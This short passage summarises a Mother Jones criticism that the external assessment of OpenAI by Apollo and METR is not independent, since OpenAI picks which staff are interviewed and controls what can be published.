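Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar criticism. It discloses that its publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but readers can check much of the criticism against the assessors' own announcements. Apollo, for example, says OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can interview. Apollo can publish what those staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. METR had proposed in October that companies allow private interviews with staff. Without them, an employee afraid to warn the public may be equally afraid to warn the assessor.
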